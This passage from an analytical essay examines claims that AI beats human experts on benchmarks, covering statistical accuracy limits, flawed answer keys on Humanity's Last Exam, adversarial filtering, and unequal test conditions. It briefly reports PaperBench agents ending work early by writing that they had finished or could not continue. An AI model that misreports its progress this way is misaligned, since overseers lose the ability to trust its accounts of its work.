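The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its score against the majority's answers. Suppose the majority is wrong on a share e of the cases. The model gives the true answer at a rate a where the majority is right. Where the majority is wrong, the model repeats the mistake at a rate m and gives the true answer at a rate c. Its score is (1 − e)a + em, while its real accuracy is (1 − e)a + ec, so the score understates the accuracy whenever c is greater than m. Xu and colleagues assume that, where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one, which makes c greater than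 m.

Suppose five experts label the same cases, any two of them agree on 72%, and a model matches the majority on 91%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert, strict limit | √((5 × 1 + 20 × 0.72)/25) | at most 88% |
| Average expert, tighter limit | √0.72 | at most 85% |
| Model | share matching the majority | at least 91% |

If these percentages are exact, the model beats the average expert on either limit. But they come from a finite number of cases, so the method must allow for sampling error. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general and very cautious rule about how far an average can differ from its long-run value. With 1,000 cases, the confidence in this example is about 9% using the strict limit and 91% using the tighter one. With 10,000 cases, even the strict limit gives more than 99%. A low figure means that the method cannot confirm the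 model's lead, not that the model is probably worse.

The method has been applied to two language tasks. In one, annotators judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. By the strict limit, the average annotator's accuracy was at most 96.0%, and the model StructBERT scored 97.1%. But the test had only 1,821 sentences, and the confidence was 62%. In the other task, people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The strict limit was 90.4%, the best model scored 91.9%, and with 10,000 items the confidence was 99.99%. Both confidence figures use the tighter limit. When the film sentences had to be sorted into five categories instead of two, no model came close to the human limit.

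The theorem concerns the average person, but the same inequality can also limit individuals. If i and j agree on 72% of cases and j is right on at least 80%, then i can be right on at most 72/80, or 90%. We can estimate j's minimum accuracy from how often j matches the most common answer among the other experts, under the same assumption that applies to the model. If each pair of the five experts agrees on 72% of cases, and each expert matches the most common answer among the others on 80%, then none of them can be more than 90% accurate, and a model at 91% would beat them all. Confirming a one-point margin would require a very large test, and the result would still apply only to the experts in the group.

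### How shared mistakes produce a false certificate

The method depends on assumptions about the true answers, which nobody can see. Xu and colleagues tested these assumptions on two artificial tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape in 100 images per task. Both assumptions held, and the limits were correct. But shapes in a picture are unlikely to mislead people and models in the same way, whereas a model trained on experts' judgements may learn their mistakes too.

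In a hypothetical test, five experts and a model judge a large number of cases. 10% of the cases are traps, where three experts give the same wrong answer and the other two are right. The experts rotate between these two groups from trap to trap. On the other cases, each expert is right 95% of the time. The model has learned to give the majority's wrong answer on the traps and is right on 98% of the other cases.

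| | Real accuracy | What the method concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 89.5% | at most 94% |
| Model | 88.2% | at least 98% |

The method certifies the model as better than the average expert, although the model is slightly worse. More cases would only raise confidence in this wrong conclusion. The limit on the experts is correct, but the limit on the model fails because the model makes the same mistake whenever the majority is wrong.

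To remedy this, Xu and colleagues recommend finding the true answers for some of the cases. For example, a laboratory could check a few hundred diagnoses by biopsy. The most useful cases are those where the majority of experts is wrong, because they show directly whether the model gives the true answer more often than it repeats their mistake.

### The ceiling that imperfect raters allow

An essay has no single true mark, but some raters are harsher, more tired or less careful than others. Researchers often treat the agreement between two human raters as the highest an automated scorer could reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that the real limit is higher.

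In this argument, each mark is a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average mark the essay would get from many raters. The answer key is the average of two raters' marks. Averaging two independent errors halves their variance, so the key is more reliable than either rater. A good automated scorer can therefore agree with the key more closely than the raters agree with each other.

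Let ρ₁ be the reliability of one rater's marks, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between essays. The average of two raters' marks has reliability ρ₂ = 2ρ₁/(1 + ρ₁). The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. When the two sets of marks being compared have the same average and spread, kappa is close to their ordinary correlation, and this gives three reference points.

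| Comparison | Formula | If ρ₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater with another | ρ₁ | 0.50 |
| A new rater of the same quality with the key | √(ρ₁ρ₂) | 0.58 |
| A perfect scorer with the key | √ρ₂ | 0.82 |

These are almost exactly the average values for ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. The best reported model reached 0.685 there, well above the agreement between two raters and well below the ceiling of 0.816. On ASAP, an older set of school essays, agreement between raters was 0.754, the ceiling was 0.926, and the best reported model reached 0.817. Both models beat the score expected of a single new rater (0.577 on ELLIPSE and 0.805 on ASAP), but these comparisons are approximate because the researchers prepared the data differently.

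The same reasoning shows why people who helped write the key should not provide the human baseline. With ρ₁ = 0.5, a rater whose mark makes up half of the key would correlate with it at 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a perfect scorer, because the key includes the rater's own errors. GPQA's validators had a similar advantage, since their answers helped decide which questions stayed in the exam.

Uto assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters overvalue long essays, averaging their marks does not remove the bias. The shared mistake makes them agree more closely, which raises the estimated ceiling and, as with the trap cases, makes the key look more trustworthy than it is. A scorer that ignores length will match the key less well.

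Estimates of such ceilings can also vary widely with the statistical method when few people judge each item. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined online comments labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 labellers per comment. With seven categories of emotion, estimates of the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. The same classifier could therefore look close to its ceiling or far from it. The only conclusion that held under every method was that about a third or more of a typical classifier's errors were unavoidable.

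When a classifier beats its estimated ceiling, Inoshita treats the result as a sign of leaked answers, a mismatched test or a ceiling set too low, never as superhuman performance. Xu and colleagues treat a score above their human limit as evidence of superhuman performance. The two rules are compatible because the limits measure different things. Xu and colleagues' limit is the average person's accuracy, which a better candidate can exceed, while Inoshita's is how well anyone could predict the answers in the key, so exceeding it indicates a problem with the test.

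## What does the claim that experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam rest on?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. Its organisers reported no human score, and no one else appears to have measured one, but articles often state that human experts score around 90% while AI models do badly. The 90% may well come from confusion with MMLU, an older exam whose expert score is itself partly guesswork.

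### How the exam was built

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got in could also become a co-author of the paper about the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

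The organisers' platform first tested every draft question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed this adversarial filtering only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

| Stage | Questions |
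|---|---|
| Attempts to stump the models | more than 70,000 |
| Sent to human reviewers after the models failed | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after review | about 6,000 |
| Public exam | 2,500 |

The reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields, graded each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Reviewers did not have to verify that the official solution was fully correct. The first public version, described in *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), had 3,000 questions. After its release, the organisers offered rewards for finding errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

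Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and no other subject area makes up more than 11%. Some questions need long reasoning, and others depend on a fact that few people have ever needed. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Even an excellent biologist or Hebrew scholar could be unable to answer the question in their own field.

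### Tracing the 90%

The results table in the Nature paper lists eight AI models and no people. The paper describes "a marked gap" between the models and "the expert human frontier", but its evidence for how well experts would perform is that experts wrote the questions. The only 90% figure in its abstract refers to AI models' scores on MMLU.

It is unclear who first published 90% as a human score. The figure was in circulation by 1 August 2025, when *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam* (Bronsdon, 2025) credited it to "the benchmark's research findings". Bronsdon works for Galileo, a company that sells tools for testing AI models. The article attributes the score of nearly 90% to graduate students in one place and to experts in another. It also contradicts itself about AI, saying both that the best models score below 30% and that GPT-4 and Claude score above 80% "on identical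 questions". The exam's organisers measured 2.7% for GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4.

Given these mistakes, the 90% figure may come from a different exam, MMLU. Such models scored above 80% on MMLU, and the article itself gives a range of 85–89% for that exam. MMLU's published expert score is 89.8%, or "nearly 90%". Bronsdon or an earlier writer may have copied a set of MMLU results, including the human one, into a description of HLE, in which case the 90% figure doesn't measure how experts do on HLE. This is an inference, but it would explain the impossible AI scores as well as the human one.

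Later versions of the claim are more specific but offer no more evidence. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (February 2026) put human experts at around 90% "in their respective domains" and gave no source. AgentWiki, an online reference site, gives the same figure with the same qualification. *ReThinker* (2026), a research paper about an AI system, gives an average above 90% instead of the earlier "nearly 90%". By contrast, the vendor IntuitionLabs points out that the study did not directly measure an overall human score.

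The words "in their respective domains" make the claim more believable, since nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects. But measuring such a score would require giving each question to specialists who had not written it. On other exams, specialists tested in their own fields averaged only 65% on the full GPQA and 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has an unusually strict marking rule. It would be surprising if experts did far better on Humanity's Last Exam, which was meant to be harder than GPQA.

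The 90% could also have been the share of official answers that reviewers accepted. That would be a poor human baseline, because agreeing with an answer is easier than finding it. It also doesn't match the organisers' estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, which would put agreement at about 85%.

In one sense, the people who contributed the questions together score 100%, because the answer key consists of their own answers. They would still score 100% however many of those answers were wrong.

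### What the exam's errors allow

The 15.4% comes from the organisers' audits. Before the release, they recruited students from top US universities to fully solve samples of questions. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The first round covered 200 questions, after which the organisers removed or revised other questions with similar faults. The second round covered another 200. The paper does not report the share of questions that the students solved before any discussion, which would have been the closest thing to a human baseline.

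If every disagreement meant that the answer key was wrong, a candidate who was always right would score about 85%. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval for this maximum runs from roughly 80% to 90%. Experts who averaged 90% would therefore have to be nearly perfect or share some of the key's mistakes. The maximum is a little higher if some of the disputed questions were ambiguous.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, found a higher error rate in chemistry and biology. It checked the 321 text-only questions in these subjects with its own AI literature-search agent and some independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, and the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's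 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

The organisers replied in the Nature paper with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. Using several reviewers per question, they found disagreement on about 18%. When a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They gave examples of reviewers who knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which the literature may not cover, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

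Several reviewers and a reply from the question's contributor should remove many false alarms. But the contributor has a reason to defend the question and may be the only person in the discussion who knows the unpublished result. An expert who answers from the published literature loses the point whether the literature or the contributor is mistaken, so who is right hardly affects the human ceiling. By FutureHouse's figures, someone who knew that literature perfectly would score between 50% and 70% on these questions.

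Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They used outside experts' judgements and eight attempts per question by each of several AI models, and their own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections, and those in-house experts chose between or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The validity of the other 689 remains uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the necessary expertise or could not agree.

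More than 27% of the exam was sound, because many revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't used in marking. The models' scores can be used to estimate how many revisions changed the question or the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the text-only items with such a change and 7.8 points on the whole text-only exam. Its score on the other items stayed the same, so the changed items must make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the text-only total. The results for GPT-5.2 and three other models give the same share.

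| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised | Other items (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

If all these changes had altered the correct answer, a perfect candidate would have scored about 74% on the original text-only exam, or less if some of the uncertain questions are faulty too. The true maximum is probably higher, because some changes only fixed notation. The models' answers also matched the original answer key on 8% to 20% of the changed items, so a correct answer may sometimes have earned the point before the revision.

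Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to say what share of the draft a model accepts when it does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips make slightly different rounding errors in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer.

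### What adversarial filtering does to the comparison

Once corrected, the faulty questions were easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them and about 24% on the others. Adversarial filtering would produce this pattern because it keeps only questions that models are marked wrong on. A sound question therefore has to be hard to get through, while an easy question with a wrong answer key can get through because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

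Two other problems could each explain why the models score higher on the corrected questions than on the others. The team used AI models to suggest and check corrections, so its experts may sometimes have accepted a model's mistake, which other models would then share. The unchanged questions also include many of the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answer keys.

The filter was strong enough to turn a low error rate into a high one. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got through. If 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key and all of these stumped the models, they would make up 16% of the questions that went to reviewers, about the same as the organisers' estimate for the finished exam. The error rate could therefore be this high even if the contributors were careful. The reviewers were poorly placed to catch the errors because they did not have to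 verify the answers.

Filtering also pushed down the first AI scores. About four in five attempts to write a question that the models couldn't answer failed, partly because each draft was tested on several models, one correct answer was usually enough to reject it, and contributors could reword a question and try again. The same models scored very low on the questions that were left: GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that these results looked so different from those on other exams because everything AI could answer had been rejected. The scores were above zero mainly because models do not always give the same answer twice. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

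The exam's makers did not also remove the questions that people could answer. Suppose that an AI and a specialist can each answer 70% of 1,000 draft questions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The makers keep only the 300 questions that the AI got wrong. The specialist will score about 70% on the finished exam and the AI close to zero, although they are equally good. If the makers had instead kept the 300 questions that the specialist got wrong, the scores would be reversed.

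People and AI models find some of the same questions hard, so removing the questions that models answered correctly probably lowers the experts' score too. Similar AI models share more mistakes with each other than with people. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions.

The distortion fades as new models make different mistakes. In the example, a second AI that was no better than the first, but whose errors were unrelated to the first's, would score 70%. Some of the later rise in HLE scores may therefore reflect the filter's weakening effect rather than a gain in ability. The popular 2025 comparison, with experts at 90% and AI below 10%, was unreliable because nobody had measured the experts' score and the exam's design had lowered the AI scores.

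### What the AI scores show about experts

AI scores rose quickly after the exam's release. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the organisers' tests, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, according to Live Science. That was close to the 50% that the organisers had thought models could plausibly pass by the end of 2025.

Gemini's 48.4% on the whole exam is probably more than any one person could score from memory. A mathematician who answered every mathematics question correctly and no others would score 41%, or less because of errors in the answer key. To match Gemini, the mathematician would also need to answer about one in eight of the remaining questions correctly, in subjects from classics to organic chemistry. A real mathematician would miss many of the mathematics questions too, because they cover far more of the field than anyone masters.

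This lead reflects breadth more than expertise. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) uses the answers of 29 language models to test whether the exam's eight subject areas measure separate abilities or one general one. Even if a single ability explains most of the differences between models, it would not explain most of those between people, who spend years on one subject and may know almost nothing of another. The harder comparison is with a group of specialists who each answer the questions in their own field. If the attainable maximum is about 85%, such a group could have scored as much as 36 points above Gemini's 48.4%, or well below it.

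Scores obtained with tools need a separate comparison. To find questions that were too easy to look up, the organisers tested search-enabled versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models, then checked by hand the questions that the models could answer only with a search. A better search agent may find answers that these models missed, or even the exam itself, since the questions and answers are public. A high score with web access could therefore come from expert reasoning, skilful searching or a leaked answer. Specialists with the same access might also score much higher than they would without it.

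Testers have started to replace the original exam. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the highest score that errors in the answer key allow. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy evaluation. Its overall index uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions that models take without tools.

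The missing human score matters less as models approach the attainable maximum. If the organisers' error rate is right, even a perfect group of specialists would score only about 5 points higher than a model that scored 80% without tools. A score of 95% would suggest that the audits overestimated the errors or that the model had seen the answers in training. To help detect models that have seen the answers, the organisers keep a private set of questions that developers cannot train on.

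## Did the experts and the AI sit the exam under the same conditions?

Humanity's Last Exam has no human score, but even a carefully measured human score can be misleading. People's scores depend on how long they have, what they can look up and how hard they try. AI scores depend on similar things, and people and AI systems rarely take an exam under the same conditions.

### One exam, four human scores

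The *HumanVQA* audit of 101 visual benchmarks found only one stated time limit, and 28 benchmarks that gave a human score without saying how many people took part. The Caltech researchers who did the audit also tested how much such details matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to one right and one wrong option. People saw each image either for as long as they liked or for 80 milliseconds, which is enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. They read the question either before or after the image.

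| How people saw the image | People's score | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% | |
| Own pace, question afterwards | 75.8% | |
| Own pace, question first | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

Seven of the 20 models were therefore above or below human level depending on a detail that benchmark reports almost never include. Scores differed by 14 points overall between the hardest and easiest conditions, and by 24 points on one benchmark.

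The researchers point out that even 81.0% is not the highest score people could reach. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, has questions about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in the experiment reached only 60.6% under the easiest condition. The comparison is rough because the experiment used only 96 of the items, though these had just two answer options, which should have made them easier. People couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see on the screen. A model could beat people on such items without being better at interpreting images.

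The number of options also has to match. On 192 of the questions, people who saw the question first and had unlimited time scored 73.6% with two options but 57.8% with the original two to five. Guessing explains most of the drop. If people know the answer to a share k of the items and guess the rest with success rate g, then

score = k + (1 − k)g

With g at 50% and about 25%, k comes to 47% and 44%, so people knew almost as many answers in both formats.

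### Short sittings favour AI

A model can read a long paper and start on an answer within minutes. A person has to read the paper, recall half-forgotten material, try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. An exam with a short time limit may therefore measure people's speed more than their ability.

Suppose an expert could eventually solve every problem on an exam. The median problem takes four hours, and about two thirds take between one and 16 hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the share solved within t hours is

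Φ(ln(t/4)/ln 4)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, as before.

| Time per problem | Expert's score |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% |
| 1 hour | 16% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 84% |
| 64 hours | 98% |

An AI that scores 40% within minutes and never improves would beat this expert if the time limit were below about three hours per problem, and lose if it were longer. The human teams in the FrontierMath contest had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Even if a team's five members had worked separately, they would have had less than one person-hour per problem, and a typical problem on that exam takes a specialist several hours.

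*PaperBench* (2025), which asks an AI to replicate the results of machine-learning papers from scratch, found a similar crossover in real work. For the human baseline, eight people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs made three attempts at each of four papers. OpenAI's o1 model led at first but mostly levelled off after an hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but overtook o1 after 24 hours. *PaperBench* notes that this matches the RE-Bench study by Wijk and colleagues (2024), which used seven open-ended research engineering tasks in machine learning.

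Several conditions favoured the people, so the result is weaker than it sounds. After a week, only the best of the three human attempts at each paper continued, while o1's curve averages three runs. Participants worked part-time over four weeks, so they could think between sessions without that time being counted. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline measures people working with AI.

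Newer models make better use of long sittings. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The researchers ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time (about four minutes for a typical task) to the full time. All six scored higher with more time. OpenAI's models led when time was short, but Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit.

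In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an AI agent writes tasks to test another model. When Kimi K3 was the agent and had 180 minutes instead of 45, its scores rose on all three sets of tasks, from 0.31 to 0.56, from 0.06 to 0.44 and from 0.18 to 0.62. With more time, it could try its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not have done by reasoning alone.

So it is no longer generally true that AI stops improving after the first hour. Neither study reports human scores, so we don't know whether people still overtake AI. *OWE-Bench* also stops at 18 hours, before the point where people passed o1. There were signs that the AI's scores were levelling off, since an extra hour beyond the full limit added only half a point on two tasks.

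Researchers rarely test people on long tasks because doing so is expensive. METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 collection but had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

### Tools and computing budget

A tool gives more help to whichever side is worse at the task without it. A calculator would probably have prevented the arithmetic slips that lost the gold medallist two points on the MATH exam. Web access helps people look up what a model may already have learned in training, but it also lets a model find obscure papers quickly. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too.

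In one informal comparison, web search made no visible difference to an AI's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in the ChatGPT app, where it could search the web. It also solved six in Epoch AI's usual set-up, which provides the programming language Python but no search. It solved only four problems in both set-ups, so luck could easily hide a moderate benefit from searching.

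A larger computing budget favours the AI, and a tight one can hide what it can do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models were increasingly reaching the limit on how much text they could read and write per FrontierMath problem, so Epoch AI raised it tenfold in November 2025. The limit is now one million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems 24 hours to solve the same ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The project's organisers concluded that more computing can significantly improve on the results of a single query, though a difference of two problems out of ten could be luck.

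Extra attempts help AI most when something can pick out the best one. On *OWE-Bench*, taking the best of eight attempts at each task raised Claude Fable 5.2's score from 54.6% to 68.3%, but the official grader picked the best attempt. When agents chose by the scores they had measured while working, they kept only about half of the gain. People can also benefit from repeated attempts, as the best-of-three rule in *PaperBench* shows.

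### Pay, effort and practice

Low pay or weak motivation lowers the human score, which favours the AI. *HumanVQA* included eight attention checks in its main online experiment to detect carelessness. Of the 100 participants it kept, 84 passed every check and nobody failed more than two. Such checks catch people who click without reading, but they would miss a mathematician who gives up on a hard problem after ten minutes because the prize is small. For an expert exam, a bonus for correct answers is probably a better safeguard.

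AI agents, like human experts, can stop before they have done their best. In *PaperBench*, most models often ended early, after writing that they had finished or could not continue. When the testers removed the option to stop early and told the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. The same changes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, putting it behind o1.

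Practice with the format also matters. A developer can try many instructions for the AI on sample questions before the real test. The human experts in a baseline often see the format for the first time, and may lose points on an unfamiliar rule, such as having to select every correct statement in a list. This usually favours the AI, although candidates for a medical licence or a mathematical olympiad have practised for months or years. A fair baseline would give people sample questions, feedback and time to settle on a strategy.

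### Had the AI seen the questions before?

Contamination of the training data favours the AI, but it can be hard to say what counts as contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a solution already in the literature towards combining known results in a way that can count as real research.

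GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one FrontierMath problem seems to lie between the two. Epoch AI reports that the model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A human expert who found the preprint would deserve the point, so the model arguably does too, but its solution is weaker evidence of reasoning ability than the author intended.

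The more serious worry is that a developer has the exam itself. Epoch AI evaluated models on 48 problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4. OpenAI had access to 28 of them, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material. Most other developers have seen only the twelve public samples from the whole exam, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

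OpenAI's models did worse on the 28 problems, whereas we would expect them to do better if they had memorized the solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its other reports give the rest.

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
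| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of over-fitting, meaning that it did not do better on problems its developer had seen. The model scored 32 points higher on the held-out problems than on the other 28. By the formula in the first section, the 95% interval for this difference is about 6 to 58 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The held-out problems may have been easier, or the other 28 may have contained more of the errors that Epoch AI later corrected.

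Either explanation makes the test less reassuring. If the held-out problems were easier, a model could have memorized a few of the other 28 and still have scored lower on them. A better check would compare scores on the two parts for models from companies that had access to neither. If those models did better on the held-out problems by an even larger margin, some of the OpenAI models' success on the other 28 might come from earlier access.

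This worry applies less to the newest results. Version 2 removed seven Tier 4 problems, leaving 41 private ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of them. If Epoch AI has otherwise kept the same split, at least 13 held-out problems remain, even if all seven removed problems were held out. Astra must then have solved at least 12 held-out problems, which it could not have done by memorizing OpenAI's share.

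### Would people pass a test of consistency?

An expert who solves a problem once can usually solve it again, but AI models sometimes fail on questions they have just answered correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this with an exam of easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 questions into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, for instance with different names or a different layout.

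The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single attempt. Under the strictest rule, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% under this rule, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kelly and colleagues estimated these scores from six runs per question. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

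C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A single wrong answer among the family's 24 therefore cuts its score from 100% to 33%, since C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) is 5/15. More reasoning before each answer helped. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3% instead of 92.4%.

The human participants faced a much easier rule. Four people answered each original question once, at their own pace and without tools such as calculators or web search. They scored 90.8% on the questions in the final exam, below the top five models' single-attempt scores. They weren't asked to repeat questions or answer the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

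People would almost certainly lose points too, but how many depends on whether they keep making the same mistakes. If every person always failed on the same families and never made mistakes on the others, the score would stay at 91%. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, the score would fall to 0.908¹⁶, or 21%.

The models' results give a basis for a guess between these extremes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been independent, its score would have fallen from 97.8% in a single attempt to 70% over 16 answers. It scored 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Its 16 answers carried the same risk of a mistake as about 3.6 independent ones (ln 0.924/ln 0.978). For the other four top models, the figure is between about 4.7 and 5.6. If people's mistakes clustered to the same degree, they would score roughly 58% to 71% under the strict rule, lower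 than any of the five models.

That guess could be too low. A reviewer attributed all the human errors on the final questions to the people rather than to unclear wording, and many such errors are slips that a second look would catch. People might check more carefully if they knew that one slip would make them lose credit for the whole family of questions, and a calculator or a letter counter would prevent some errors. The guess could also be too high, because the exam kept only original questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly. As with GPQA Diamond, using the same answers to choose the questions and to compute the score inflates the result. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%.

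The exam's makers had also selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so the selection favoured people in both ways. The newest models still beat the average person in a single attempt. But these people were not chosen as experts, and the best of them may have scored close to perfect. People did best on questions about images and worse on mathematics and logic, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images.

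### Identical conditions or each side at its best?

One view is that a fair comparison tests people and AI under the same conditions. *HumanVQA* takes this view and recommends giving both sides the same items, options and scoring, and letting people see the question first and view the image at their own pace. Using the same conditions makes it easier to repeat the comparison and to find out why one side did better. However, the conclusion applies only to those conditions, and the same limit can hold back one side much more than the other.

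The other view is that each side should work in whatever way suits it best. METR researcher joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that testers should let a model keep working until its score levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost. joelbkr notes that a task on one benchmark would probably take a person several hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while AI agents spend a few dollars at most. The same principle would give human experts weeks, a library, a good reason to try and, if the claim concerns a group, colleagues to consult.

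The conditions chosen for an exam can decide whether the experts or the AI score higher. Suppose experts score 50% with an hour per problem and 80% with a week, while an AI scores 60% when it spends $5 per problem and 75% when it spends $500. At either budget, the AI outscores experts who have an hour but not experts who have a week.

| | Experts with an hour (50%) | Experts with a week (80%) |
|---|---|---|
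| AI with $5 (60%) | AI leads by 10 points | experts lead by 20 points |
| AI with $500 (75%) | AI leads by 25 points | experts lead by 5 points |

"Identical conditions" is also ambiguous, because it could mean equal time or equal money, and these can be very different. Running GPT-6 Astra on ten First Proof problems cost $36, or $3.60 each. At $200 an hour, the rate in *STREAM (ChemBio)*'s invented example, $3.60 would pay for about one minute of an expert's time. ProofCouncil's $189 per problem would pay for a little under an hour. A comparison at equal cost is useful to someone deciding whom to hire, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how well the best mathematicians can solve problems that take them days.

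To show that an AI exceeds the best human experts, the experts need to be tested in conditions close to their best, because the claim is about the most that humans can do. Experts who lost to an AI when hurried might have done better with another day. The AI doesn't need equally favorable conditions. If it wins with a small budget and a single attempt against experts who had all the time they wanted, a larger budget or more attempts could only strengthen the result, but if it loses, it might still win with a larger budget.

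## Do contests and unsolved problems give a firmer answer?

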